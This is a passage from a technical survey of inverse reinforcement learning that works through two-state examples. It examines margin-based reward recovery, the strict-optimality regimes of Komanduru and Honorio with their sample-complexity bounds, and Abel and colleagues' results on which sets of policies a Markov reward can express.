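No fixed margin can hold against every policy. A policy that follows "go to s1" but errs one time in a million has counts almost equal to (1, 1), so its value is almost the same under any bounded reward. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, avoid the problem by requiring a wide margin only over policies that differ a lot from the demonstration. For a single demonstration, their program is to minimise

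½‖w‖² + Cζ

subject to w·μ_E + ζ ≥ w·μ(π) + L(π) for every policy π. The loss L(π) measures how far π departs from the demonstration, and it must add up over the state-action pairs that π visits. The slack ζ absorbs any shortfall, at a price C per unit.

The zero reward is allowed, but it requires slack equal to the largest loss of any policy. Ratliff and colleagues start their algorithm from the zero reward. At each step, the algorithm finds the best policy under the current reward plus the loss, then moves the weights towards the demonstration's counts and away from that policy's counts. In the two-state example, with "go to s1" as the demonstration, the first policy it finds is "always stay", so the first step lowers the reward in s0 and raises it in s1.

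Let the loss be the discounted number of steps on which a policy's action differs from the demonstrator's. "Always stay" then has a loss of 2, choosing actions at random has a loss of 1, and "always switch" has a loss of 2/3. The value gaps are r1 − r0 multiplied by 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so all three constraints reduce to r1 − r0 ≥ 2. Every other policy gives the same constraint, including the one that errs one time in a million. The smallest reward that satisfies this constraint is (−1, 1), and the program returns it whenever C is at least 1. For a smaller C it returns (−C, C), which is never zero.

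Whether the required margin rules out the zero reward depends on the loss. For path planning without loops, Ratliff and colleagues suggest counting the states that a policy visits and the teacher did not. That works on a large map, where the teacher visits few of the squares. In the two-state example, the teacher's policy "go to s1" visits both states, so every policy has zero loss and the zero reward minimises the objective. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, discuss a related method that scores actions directly. They write that, without a required margin, minimising its objective attempts to score the demonstrated action above the others. But scoring every action zero also reaches the minimum, so the required margin helps exclude that solution as well as improving generalisation, the benefit they credit it with.

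The loss also determines which reward the program returns when no reward fits the demonstrator, as with "always switch". Let d = r1 − r0. When the loss counts every differing action, "always stay" has a loss of 2 and "go to s1" has a loss of 1. The slack must then be at least 2 − 2d/3 and at least 1 + d/3, so the smallest possible slack is at d = 1. With a high enough C, the program returns (−½, ½), a preference for s1. If the loss counts differing actions only in s1, "always stay" has no loss because it never leaves s0, while "go to s1" still has a loss of 1. The smallest possible slack is then at d = −1, and the program returns (½, −½), a preference for s0.

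"Always switch" is optimal under neither reward. The slack shows this, at 4/3 in one case and 2/3 in the other, but an observer who reads only the reward will miss it. Ratliff and colleagues recommend marking particular state-action pairs as bad choices to build in prior knowledge. That is sensible for training a robot, but it means the reward partly reflects what the trainer already believed.

"Maximum Margin Planning" describes its method as agnostic about whether a real reward exists, and evaluates the routes it plans rather than whether the learned reward matches what the demonstrator wanted. After training on a path that followed a road in a satellite image, the method planned routes along roads in a separate region, and after training on a path that kept to the trees, it planned routes through the trees there. On laser data from a helicopter survey, a classifier that predicted the next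 move was right 70% to 85% of the time but produced poor routes, and the learned costs produced better ones. The learned reward carried over to new ground, which is useful evidence about imitation but little evidence about whether the reward was the demonstrator's own.

### The gap over a single baseline policy

Fixing one poor policy in advance and maximising the demonstrator's gap over it takes less computation. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* does this with recorded behaviour, for state-action rewards between −1 and 1. It first estimates the feasible reward set, with tolerances for sampling error and for a slightly suboptimal demonstrator. It then picks the reward in that set that maximises r·(d_E − d_sub), where d_E and d_sub are the discounted visit frequencies of the demonstrator and of a suboptimal policy, and it suggests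 a random policy for the latter. A trivial reward gives a gap of zero, so any reward with a positive gap is non-trivial.

The experiments used random environments with 10 states and two actions, one with a reward of 1.0 in every state and the other 0.9. The demonstrator took the better action only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for the random policy. This is a hard test because an agent that randomises in every state is exactly optimal only if all actions tie, so without the tolerances only trivial rewards would be feasible. Over 200 runs at each sample size, the linear programs generally recovered the optimal behaviour more accurately than a maximum-likelihood method. Too small a tolerance for suboptimality leads to trivial rewards, according to the paper, but the smaller of the two values tested did better, with the tolerance for sampling error still in place. Adding human comparisons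 between pairs of trajectories improved the results further, especially when the comparisons also indicated how much better one trajectory was.

Kim and colleagues extended the approach in 2026 to several demonstrators, who need not be optimal. The observer declares a maximum shortfall for each, and the feasible set contains every reward under which all of them stay within their limits. Their normalisation excludes the zero reward from this set but not the constant reward. No further data can remove the constant reward, because no demonstrator falls short under it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set never grows as demonstrators are added, and they bound how badly an unseen optimal agent could do under any reward that remains. The constant reward also satisfies this bound, so a set can score perfectly on recovery while still containing it.

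Three additions help exclude the zero reward. First, if the observer knows that one demonstrator outperforms another by some positive amount, requiring the reward to reproduce that gap excludes every trivial reward. Second, requiring actions that no demonstrator took to be worse by some δ helps exclude the constant reward, but the paper's theorem guarantees this only if some policy takes such actions often enough for the penalty to exceed the smallest declared shortfall. Third, the method chooses the reward that maximises the gap between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy.

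They tested the last rule on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. When each demonstrator knew just one shortcut, the optimal policy's shortfall under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a maximum-entropy method, which fits a reward by assuming that better actions are more likely, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic with five tools, using demonstrators that each knew one tool. The learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method. A constant reward would have scored 50%. These are good results for rewards learned from poor demonstrators, in settings where the experimenters knew which behaviour was better.

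Kim and colleagues ask for a baseline that the observer knows, or assumes, to be much worse than the demonstrators. When the agent's goals are unknown, that assumption presupposes part of the answer. Suppose the demonstrator is again "always switch", rewards depend only on the state, and a small shortfall is permitted. The demonstrator's counts differ from those of random action by (−1/6, 1/6), so with random action as the baseline, the rule picks a reward that favours s1. With "go to s1" as the baseline, the difference is (1/3, −1/3) and the rule picks a reward that favours s0. If no shortfall is permitted, only constant rewards remain, and neither baseline can produce a preference.

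A poor baseline can also leave several rewards tied, even when the agent's behaviour fits a goal perfectly. Suppose an agent can move between any of three states, and it starts in s0, goes to s2 and stays there. If the baseline stays in s0 forever, the gap is r2 − r0, which does not depend on r1. With rewards between −1 and 1, (−1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1) both maximise the gap, although the agent would do just as well in s1 under the second. A random baseline also visits s1, so the rule then returns (−1, −1, 1).

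## Which policies can be strictly optimal when reward depends only on the state

Apprenticeship learning succeeds when the learner earns as much reward as the expert. A reward function with ties can meet that standard without identifying which of the tied actions the expert took. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a reward can be useless for replicating the expert's policy. Their 2019 paper had therefore gone back to comparing single actions and required a reward that makes the observed policy strictly optimal. In that paper, the reward depends only on the state, and the observer knows the policy but has to estimate the transition probabilities from data.

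### A vector for each alternative action

Take a state s and an action a that the policy π does not choose there. Komanduru and Honorio define

F_a(s) = (P_π(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_π)⁻¹,

where P_π(s) and P_a(s) are the rows of the two transition matrices for state s. This is one row of Ng and Russell's optimality condition without the reward. It has one entry per state, and its product with the reward, F·R, is the gap in next-state value between the policy's action and a.

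Each row of the inverse matrix lists the discounted visit counts of an agent that starts in a given state and follows π. So F lists how many more discounted visits each state receives if the agent takes π's action now instead of a, and follows π afterwards. Suppose the policy in the two-state example is "always switch" and the agent is in s0. If it switches, it arrives in s1 and then alternates, so the discounted counts are 2/3 for s0 and 4/3 for s1. If it stays for one step, the counts are swapped. The difference is F = (−2/3, 2/3).

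A reward is also a vector, and the points at right angles to it form a plane through the origin (a line, when there are two states). F·R is positive when F lies on the side of the plane that R points to. A reward therefore makes π optimal when no F vector lies on the far side, and strictly optimal when every F vector lies strictly on the near side. The four policies of the two-state example have these vectors:

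| Policy | F in s0 | F in s1 | Rewards that make it strictly optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to s1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | r1 > r0 |
| Go to s0 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | r0 > r1 |
| Always stay | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) | none |
| Always switch | (−2/3, 2/3) | (2/3, −2/3) | none |

### Three regimes, one of them empty

Komanduru and Honorio classify IRL problems by where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the F vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

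- In Regime 1, the origin is inside the hull. Every plane through the origin has F vectors on both sides, so no non-zero reward makes the policy optimal.
- In Regime 2, the origin is on the hull's boundary. Some non-zero reward makes the policy optimal, but at least one F vector always lies on the plane itself, so the policy is never strictly optimal.
- In Regime 3, the origin is outside the hull. Infinitely many rewards make the policy optimal, even if rescaled copies count as one, and some of them make it strictly optimal.

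Regime 1 can't occur as stated, because every non-zero constant reward satisfies all the constraints. The entries of every F vector sum to zero, so all the F vectors lie in one plane, at right angles to the constant rewards. The shape they form is flat and has no interior, so the origin can't be in its interior. In any two-state environment, the vectors all lie on a single diagonal line, although the drawings in the 2019 paper show them spread around the origin in two dimensions. In their 2021 paper, Komanduru and Honorio construct their examples in n − 1 dimensions for n states, using the closely related fact that the entries of the difference between two transition rows sum to zero.

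The classification works if Regime 1 instead means that no non-constant reward makes the policy optimal. The origin must then lie in the interior of the hull relative to the plane. "Always switch" is an example. Its two F vectors, (−2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −2/3), point in opposite directions with the origin midway between them, so any reward that favours one state violates the optimality condition for one of the vectors. Under the published definition, this policy belongs to Regime 2 because the non-zero reward (1, 1) makes it optimal.

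A policy can still be borderline after this correction, but only if there are at least three states. Suppose the agent can stay in its current state or move to any other, and its policy is to go from s0 to s1 and then alternate between s1 and s2 forever. The non-constant reward (0, 1, 1) makes this policy optimal. No reward makes it strictly optimal, because moving from s1 to s2 would require s2 to be worth more than s1, and moving back would require s1 to be worth more than s2.

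### Actions with the same effect

Komanduru and Honorio also assume that no F vector is zero. F_a(s) is zero when a and the policy's action lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. F_a(s)·R is then zero for every reward R, so no reward makes the policy strictly optimal.

Whether a policy can be strictly optimal depends partly on how the observer lists the actions. Suppose s1 in the two-state example had a third action, "wait", which, like "stay", leaves the agent in s1. No state-only reward would then make "go to s1" strictly optimal, although the agent moves exactly as before. If the observer treats "wait" and "stay" as one action, a state-only reward can make the policy strictly optimal again.

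The problem even affects Ng and Russell's first test, the 5 × 5 grid with the reward in the upper-right corner. If an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, "up" and "right" have the same effect in that corner, so the policy Ng and Russell set out to explain is not strictly optimal under any state-only reward, including the true one. Merging actions with identical effects is a reasonable remedy, since a state-only reward can't distinguish between them.

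Even after merging, an action that is a mixture of others can't be strictly optimal. Suppose "toss" sends the agent to s0 or s1 with equal probability. Its value is the average of the values of "stay" and "switch", so it can't exceed both, and a policy that uses "toss" in any state is never strictly optimal.

### The smallest reward with a margin of one

A problem is β-strictly separable, for β > 0, if some reward R* whose absolute values sum to one has F·R* ≥ β for every F vector. For "go to s1", F·R is r1 − r0 in both states. This is at most 1 under the scaling, so the problem is β-strictly separable for every positive β up to 1. Komanduru and Honorio note that a problem is in Regime 3 exactly when it is β-strictly separable for some β > 0, so the definition excludes no policies beyond those Regime 3 excludes unless the observer fixes β in advance.

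A fixed β would exclude agents with little control over where they go. If "switch" worked only with probability p, the largest β for "go to s1" would be 2p/(1 + p). This is 1/2 when p is 1/3 and about 0.02 when p is 0.01, even though the agent heads for s1 just as consistently in every case.

To find a reward, Komanduru and Honorio minimise ‖R‖₁ subject to F·R ≥ 1 for every F vector. This is a form of support vector machine, a standard method for separating points with a plane, and here it separates the F vectors from the origin. The zero reward and all constant rewards fail the constraint. The choice of 1 only sets the scale of R. The smallest norm that satisfies the constraint is 1/β, where β is the largest possible margin, so a smaller minimum norm means a wider margin.

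For "go to s1", the constraint is r1 − r0 ≥ 1. Every reward on the line segment from (0, 1) to (−1, 0), including the midpoint (−0.5, 0.5), has the minimum L1 norm of 1. Minimising the L2 norm instead selects only the midpoint, whose squares sum to 0.5, compared with 1 for each endpoint. The rewards tied under the L1 norm differ only by a constant, so they give the agent identical incentives, but in words they sound like different goals: reaching s1, avoiding s0, or some of each.

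The constant the program adds depends only on the norm. The L1 norm is smallest when the median reward is zero, and the L2 norm is smallest when the mean is zero. With two states, every value between r0 and r1 is a median, so the L1 solutions tie. With three freely connected states and an agent that always goes to s2, the L1 norm gives (0, 0, 1) and the L2 norm gives (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3). Komanduru and Honorio prefer the L1 norm partly because it favours sparse rewards such as (0, 0, 1).

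Komanduru and Honorio's program also requires a margin in every state. In the two-room environment, this rules out the zero reward that Ng and Russell's program could return for the second room. But because the required margin is the same in both rooms, r1 − r0 must be at least 1 in the first room and at least 2 in the second, where the agent has less control. The agent then appears to care twice as much about its target in the second room, though nothing in its behaviour supports this.

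### How much data a strict reward needs

The L1 norm has another use, and it has nothing to do with simplicity. Let F̂ be the observer's estimate of F, let ε be the largest error in any of its entries, and let R̂ be the reward that the program returns. Then

F·R̂ ≥ F̂·R̂ − ε‖R̂‖₁ ≥ 1 − ε‖R̂‖₁.

A smaller norm reduces the maximum effect of an estimation error. If ε is at most β/2, the right-hand side can't be negative, so the observed policy is optimal under R̂ in the true environment as well.

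Komanduru and Honorio then work out how many samples make the error that small. With n states and k actions, the conclusion holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples m satisfies

m ≥ (64/αβ²) · (((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² · log(4nk/δ).

This bound is of order n²/β² · log(nk). The theorem assumes that the agent can reach every state from its starting state in one step with probability at least α. This assumption fails in a large grid where the agent moves one square at a time. In the published version, d replaces n in the squared term, where d is the largest number of states that any action can lead to. This lowers the bound a great deal when each action can lead to only a few states.

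All this data is about the environment. The observer already knows what the agent does in every state, and is learning what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The 2021 paper by Komanduru and Honorio constructs many two-action environments in which the policy is the same but the reward that explains it differs. An observer who can't tell these environments apart can't choose the right reward, so the number of samples must grow at least as fast as n log n for any method to succeed more than half the time.

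As β approaches zero, the upper bound grows without limit, and Komanduru and Honorio conclude that problems in Regime 2 would need infinitely many samples. This is true for the agent that alternates between s1 and s2, if its moves sometimes slip and the observer has to estimate how often, because two of its F vectors point in exactly opposite directions. A tiny estimation error tilts them slightly towards each other or apart, and the observer finds either a reward that makes the policy strictly optimal or only constant rewards.

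The published definition also places "always switch" in Regime 2, even though this policy is not hard to classify. In a two-state environment, estimated F vectors lie on the same diagonal as the true ones, so small errors change their lengths but not their directions. Even if "switch" sometimes failed to change the state, a finite sample could still establish with high confidence that only constant rewards make the policy optimal. Regime 2 as published therefore combines policies that are hard to classify with policies that clearly fail.

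An observer usually doesn't know β, so Komanduru and Honorio suggest checking the estimated reward R̂ instead. If ‖R̂‖₁ is far below 1/ε, the observed policy is very probably optimal under R̂. This check also gives some protection against a strict reward that exists only because of estimation error, since such a reward has a very large norm.

### The experiments

Komanduru and Honorio tested the program on 30 random environments with 5 states and 5 actions and 30 with 7 of each. γ was 0.1 and β was about 0.0032. The sample-size formula without its constants, n²/β² · log(nk), gives about 8 million samples for the smaller environments and 19 million for the larger. They simulated trajectories with random actions, estimated the transition probabilities from them, and gave the same estimates to their program and to Ng and Russell's. A trial succeeded if the observed policy was optimal under the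 recovered reward in the true environment.

Their program succeeded in nearly 100% of trials soon after the number of samples reached the theoretical requirement, while Ng and Russell's program succeeded far less often. They also tried two Bayesian methods and a game-theoretic form of apprenticeship learning on the 7-state environments, and these also did far worse than their program. Ng and Russell's program probably failed because it allows a margin of zero in some states, where the slightest estimation error can make the observed action suboptimal.

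However, the success criterion requires only F·R̂ ≥ 0, which the zero reward and every constant reward satisfy without any data. A method that always returned zero would have scored 100%, so meeting the criterion doesn't by itself show that a method has found an informative reward. The new program's score is still meaningful because its constraint had already excluded such uninformative rewards.

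Komanduru and Honorio checked that every environment was β-separable before using it. The results therefore show how reliably the program finds a strict reward when one exists, but not how often it would wrongly produce one for a policy that has none. The rate of such errors matters more for goal attribution. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, objected that all the environments were small and asked for more realistic tasks. The largest environment in the paper's supplement had 10 states and 10 actions.

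### Margins on the whole feasible set

Later work often estimates the whole feasible set and postpones choosing a reward. This describes the ambiguity exactly but leaves the zero reward in the set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) nevertheless says the approach has "convincingly sorted out the issue" of ambiguity. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) study how the set changes when the observer gets the transition probabilities slightly wrong. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, H, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. They prove that a small error changes the set only slightly if the reward may depend on the state, the action and the step. This guarantee no longer holds when the set is restricted to state-only rewards or to rewards with a margin.

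Their example for state-only rewards has two steps. From s0, action a1 leads to a state s+ with probability 1/2 + ε/4 and otherwise to s−, while a2 leads to each with probability 1/2. The agent takes a1, so s+ must be worth at least as much as s−. An observer who estimates the probability of reaching s+ under a1 as 1/2 − ε/4 concludes the reverse. However small ε is, some reward in the true set is at least 1 away from every reward in the estimated set. In Komanduru and Honorio's terms, β is ε/4 here, so the number of samples their bound requires also grows as 1/ε².

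Metelli and colleagues' margin condition requires each alternative action to be either exactly as good as the policy's action or worse by at least β. As written, this rules out rewards with near-ties but allows those with exact ties, including the zero reward. Komanduru and Honorio's condition is stronger because it also rules out exact ties.

Metelli and colleagues go on to give a case in which the set with a margin becomes empty, and their proof relies on the stronger condition. In the true environment, a1 leads to s+ with probability 1/2 + ε and a2 with probability 1/2, and the agent collects the reward of s+ or s− for the remaining steps. The lead of a1 can be as large as 2 + 2ε(H − 1): 2 from the immediate rewards for the two actions, and 2ε from each later step. With ε = 0.01 and 101 steps, this is 4. If the observer's estimate makes the two actions equally likely to lead to s+, only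 the immediate rewards can differ, and the lead can't exceed 2. An observer who insists on a margin of 4 then finds no reward at all, because of an error of one percentage point. (The main text puts the estimate at 1/2 − ε, but then swapping the rewards of s+ and s− would restore the full margin. The proof in the appendix uses equal probabilities.)

An observer who accepted any positive margin, however small, would still have found a reward in this example. When rewards have a fixed range, requiring a large margin can lead an observer who is slightly wrong about the environment to conclude that the agent has no goal.

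### How many policies strictness excludes

Another NeurIPS reviewer asked how much Komanduru and Honorio lose by considering only Regime 3. The answer depends on the environment. A policy can be strictly optimal exactly when the states can be assigned values such that, in every state, the policy's action leads to a higher expected value than any other action. For any such values V, the reward R = (I − γP_π)V gives the states those values under the policy. The discount factor therefore affects which reward the observer finds, but not whether one exists.

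If there are two actions and the transition probabilities have no special pattern, requiring strict optimality excludes only two deterministic policies. The n states give n difference vectors in n − 1 dimensions, so exactly one weighted sum of them is zero, up to scaling. A policy fails only if its choices give all the weights in that sum the same sign, which happens for one policy and for its opposite, the policy that takes the other action in every state. With 10 states, 1,022 of the 1,024 deterministic policies can be strictly optimal. In the two-state example, the excluded policies are "always stay" and "always switch", which are half of the four deterministic policies.

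If the agent can instead move from any state to any state, few policies can be strictly optimal. Every state offers the same destinations, so a strictly optimal policy must move to the most valuable one from every state. This leaves only the policies that always move to one particular state, which are 3 of the 27 deterministic policies with three states and 10 of the 10 billion with ten states.

Strictness therefore excludes real behaviours as well as hard estimation problems. Some of these behaviours look purposeful, such as a guard patrolling between two posts. Strictness rules them out only in combination with a particular description of the states. Suppose the state in the two-state example also recorded where the agent was one step earlier. A state-only reward of 1 whenever the present and previous positions differ would then make "always switch" strictly optimal, and a reward of 1 whenever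 they are the same would make "always stay" strictly optimal.

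## Sets of acceptable policies that must strictly beat all others

Komanduru and Honorio looked for a reward that makes one observed policy strictly optimal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) started with a designer who wants an agent to follow any one of a set of acceptable deterministic policies. The designer needs a reward that gives each policy in the set a strictly higher value than every policy outside it. Abel and colleagues compare values from a fixed start state, s0. Their rewards are Markov, meaning that they may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier events. Such a reward might therefore make "always stay" or "always switch" strictly optimal, which no state-only reward can do.

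A constant reward fails if the designer finds even one policy unacceptable. If every policy is acceptable, there are no other policies to beat, and a constant reward correctly expresses what the designer wants. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat a reward as notation whose meaning is the ranking of policies it produces. On that reading, the zero reward means indifference, and it is wrong only for a designer who prefers some policies to others.

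The main result of the 2021 paper is that for some environments and some sets, no reward meets the requirement. This depends entirely on the strict inequality, because the zero reward would express every set in every environment if acceptable policies only had to be at least as good as the others. In an environment with one state, a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest expresses any set, so Abel and Ho overstate the result when they write as though every finite environment had an inexpressible set.

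An observer who wants to attribute a goal has no designer's list of acceptable policies. Behaviour shows one policy the agent found acceptable, but not which others it would have found just as good. The strict inequality excludes the constant reward if the observer puts only the observed policy in the set, but not if the observer puts every policy in it. The observer therefore still makes an arbitrary choice, now of the set rather than the reward.

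### States the agent never visits

In the first counterexample, the agent starts in s0 and never reaches s1. The designer accepts only the policy that takes action a2 in s0 and a1 in s1. A policy that takes a2 in both states behaves the same way from s0, so the two policies have the same value under every reward, and no reward makes the accepted policy strictly better.

The same problem arises when s1 is reachable but the policy never goes there. In the two-state example starting in s0, "always stay" and "go to s0" tie under any reward, so a designer can't make just one of them best.

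How serious this is depends on what "best" means. The table shows which policies can meet each of three standards under some state-action reward:

| Policy | Only policy with the highest value from s0 | Higher value than every other policy from both states | Strictly best action in both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to s1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Go to s0 | No | No | Yes |
| Always stay | No | No | Yes |
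| Always switch | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column is strict optimality, which every deterministic policy can achieve with an indicator reward that gives 1 for the policy's own actions and 0 for any others. Abel and colleagues use the standard in the first column for simplicity. They also consider the standard in the middle column, which requires acceptable policies to be better from every state, and note that many inexpressible sets would remain inexpressible under it. This standard is harder to meet than either of the others. For instance, "go to s1" fails it because, from s1, it ties with "always stay". The first counterexample still holds under the middle standard but not under strict optimality.

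Several researchers have argued that the designer's request makes no sense in this case. Abel and colleagues themselves compare it to an axiom from *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) that requires indifference between two policies that generate identical processes from the same state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines a goal as a preference over sequences of observations and actions, and derives preferences between policies from the sequences they produce. Two policies that produce the same sequences must then be equally good, so the request breaks the paper's assumptions before anyone looks for a reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) calls such a set inconsistent and excludes it as degenerate.

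This reply seems right if the observer only ever sees what the agent does from s0, because "always stay" and "go to s0" then look the same. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) expresses the same limit in terms of visit counts, from which one can recover a policy only in the states it visits. But an observer who can place the agent in s1, or who knows the whole policy, can tell the two policies apart, since one leaves s1 for s0 and the other stays. They still have the same value from s0, so for that observer the counterexample arises only because the policies are judged from a single state.

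### Exactly one of two

The second counterexample is harder to dismiss. Suppose the agent alternates between states s0 and s1 whatever it does, and in each state chooses between actions a1 and a2. π12 is the policy that takes a1 in s0 and a2 in s1, and π11, π21 and π22 are named the same way. The designer accepts π12 and π21, the policies that take a1 in exactly one state.

With γ at 0.5 and a start in s0, the discounted visits are 4/3 to s0 and 2/3 to s1. The value of π12 is therefore 4/3 times the reward for a1 in s0 plus 2/3 times the reward for a2 in s1. Writing out the other three values in the same way gives

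V(π12) + V(π21) = V(π11) + V(π22),

because each side contains all four rewards with the same weights. Suppose π12 and π21 both have the highest possible value, V*. The right side then equals 2V*, and since neither of its terms can exceed V*, both must equal V*. Making the two acceptable policies optimal makes the other two optimal as well.

All four policies behave differently from the start, so the objection about unvisited states doesn't apply. Requiring acceptable policies to choose a best action in every state doesn't help either. If π12 and π21 both do so, then a1 and a2 are both best in s0 and in s1, and any combination of them is optimal. Abel and colleagues add that no choice of transition probabilities or discount factor makes the set expressible.

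Their other examples look more like ordinary instructions, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid. In a plain-language summary also called *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that should go all the way around an obstacle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. A reward that makes both routes optimal also makes it optimal to turn back halfway. Whether a clockwise step is good depends on the direction the robot was already going, which can't be determined from its position.

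Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to an axiom they call temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, an earlier step can shrink a preference between two continuations by a factor between 0 and 1, but can't reverse it. The designer in the counterexample wants a2 in s1 after a1 in s0, but a1 in s1 after a2 in s0, which is a reversal. Bowling and colleagues also mention later work that solves the problem by constructing a richer state. For the robot, adding its last direction of travel to the state and rewarding it for continuing that way would be enough. As with the guard patrolling between two posts, the failure depends on how the states are described.

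Miura keeps the same states but gives the reward two components, and a policy is acceptable if its total on each component reaches a threshold. Action a2 gives 1 on the first component and −1 on the second, a1 gives 0 on both, the thresholds are 2 and −8, and γ is 0.9. The discounted number of times the agent takes a2 must therefore lie between 2 and 8. That number is 0 for π11, 10 for π22, and about 4.7 and 5.3 for the two acceptable policies. Miura proves that, with enough components, this method can separate any set of deterministic policies from the rest, as long as no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. With rewards of this form, the strict requirement rules out only distinctions between policies that behave the same from the start.

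### Acceptable policies of unequal value

Abel and colleagues define two versions of the requirement. The equal version requires all acceptable policies to share the highest value, while the range version lets their values differ as long as each beats every unacceptable policy. "Exactly one of two" fails both, because two sums can't be equal if both terms in one are larger than both terms in the other.

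The two versions differ when, in the same alternating environment, the designer accepts every policy except π22. If π11, π12 and π21 have equal values, the equation above forces π22 to have that value too, so the equal version is impossible. The range version is possible with a reward of 1 for a1 and 0 for a2, which gives π11, π12, π21 and π22 values of 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0.

Miura gives a test that is close to the range version. A reward and a threshold can separate the two groups exactly when no mixture of acceptable policies has the same visit counts as a mixture of unacceptable ones. "Exactly one of two" fails this test because an even mixture of π12 and π21 has the same counts as an even mixture of π11 and π22.

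The range version is reasonable for a designer who can tolerate some variation, but it is a poor basis for goal attribution. In the example, π21 is acceptable although it earns a third of what the agent could earn. An observer using the range version could say that the agent avoids the worst policy, but not that it maximises the reward. The formal definition requires each acceptable policy to come within some ε of the optimum, but the designer can set ε after choosing the reward, so this adds no further restriction.

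### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues turn the equal version into a linear program:

1. List the "fringe", meaning every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. For each acceptable policy and each fringe policy, compute the discounted visit counts from s0, counting each state-action pair separately.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and each fringe policy to fall short of it by at least ε.
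4. Find the reward that maximises ε. If the largest ε is positive, return that reward. Otherwise, report that no reward works.

Checking only the fringe is enough because an agent can improve any non-optimal policy by changing its action in a single state, and can repeat this until it reaches an optimal policy. If the chain of improvements starts from an acceptable policy, it can't leave the set, because the first policy outside would be a fringe policy, which has a lower value. Some optimal policy is therefore acceptable. A chain from an unacceptable policy to that optimal policy has to pass through the fringe. The unacceptable policy is therefore worth no more than some fringe policy, and every fringe policy is worth less than every acceptable one.

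This saves a lot of work. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, so a single acceptable policy has 80 rivals, but only 8 of them are on the fringe. (The paper bounds the size of the fringe by the number of actions times the number of acceptable policies, which would be 3 here. The bound needs an extra factor for the number of states, but the method still runs in polynomial time.)

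The ε in step 3 excludes the zero reward. Abel and colleagues make this point in their proof for a related problem, where the designer ranks policies and the zero reward would satisfy every weak inequality. The published pseudocode doesn't limit the size of the rewards, so ε can grow without limit whenever a suitable reward exists, as in Ng and Russell's program without its cap. When none exists, the largest ε is 0, which the zero reward attains. In practice a solver needs a cap, and its size affects the value of ε but not whether ε is positive.

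For example, suppose "go to s1" is the only acceptable policy in the two-state example, where the start state is s0 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The fringe consists of "always stay" and "always switch". The program returns a reward of 1 for staying in s1 and 0 for everything else, with ε = 1. If "always stay" is the only acceptable policy instead, "go to s0" is on the fringe and has the same visit counts as "always stay", so ε can't exceed 0 and the program reports failure.

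### Which sets can be exactly optimal

Abel and colleagues left open how to describe the inexpressible sets in general. Skalse and Abate (2024) do this for sets of optimal policies, including policies that randomise, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*. A set of policies is exactly the optimal set for some reward if and only if each state s can be given a non-empty list of allowed actions, o(s), so that the policies in the set are exactly those that use only allowed actions, in any mixture.

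Given the lists, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. Conversely, all optimal policies for a given reward share the same optimal action values, so o(s) is the list of actions with the highest value in s.

If every list contains every action, the reward in the proof is 0 everywhere, which is the degenerate reward. At the other extreme, each list has one action and the optimal set is a single deterministic policy. The two-state example has three possible lists in each state, so nine of the 15 non-empty sets of deterministic policies can be optimal sets. The other six are the four sets of three policies and the two pairs whose members differ in both states.

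The characterisation assumes that an optimal policy chooses a best action in every state. It can fail under Skalse and Abate's definition, which judges optimality by value from the starting distribution. Suppose the agent starts in s0 and every action gives a reward of 1, except switching in s1, which gives 0. "Always stay", "go to s0" and "go to s1" all have a value of 2 from s0, while "always switch" has a value of 4/3. The first three policies are therefore optimal, but no choice of lists can produce exactly that set. The characterisation holds if the agent has some chance of starting in each state.

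For a single acceptable policy, the choice of standard matters less. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the visit counts of deterministic policies are the corners of the set of all achievable visit counts. Each corner is the only optimum under some reward, so a designer can single out any deterministic behaviour that the agent can show from its start state. The strict inequality restricts which policies can be optimal together, but it doesn't rule out any individual deterministic behaviour.

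### Experiments on random sets

Abel and colleagues estimated how often a reward exists by running their program on 200 random sets for each data point. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, randomly generated transition probabilities and γ = 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the size of the set, the randomness of the transitions, and the "spread" of the set, which is roughly the number of states in which its policies differ.

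In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, so the problem is not limited to contrived cases. More sets were expressible in the range version than in the equal version. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets grew larger and as their policies became more spread out. Abel and colleagues call the effect of spread perhaps the most striking, but they caution that the trends probably depend on the environments they chose.

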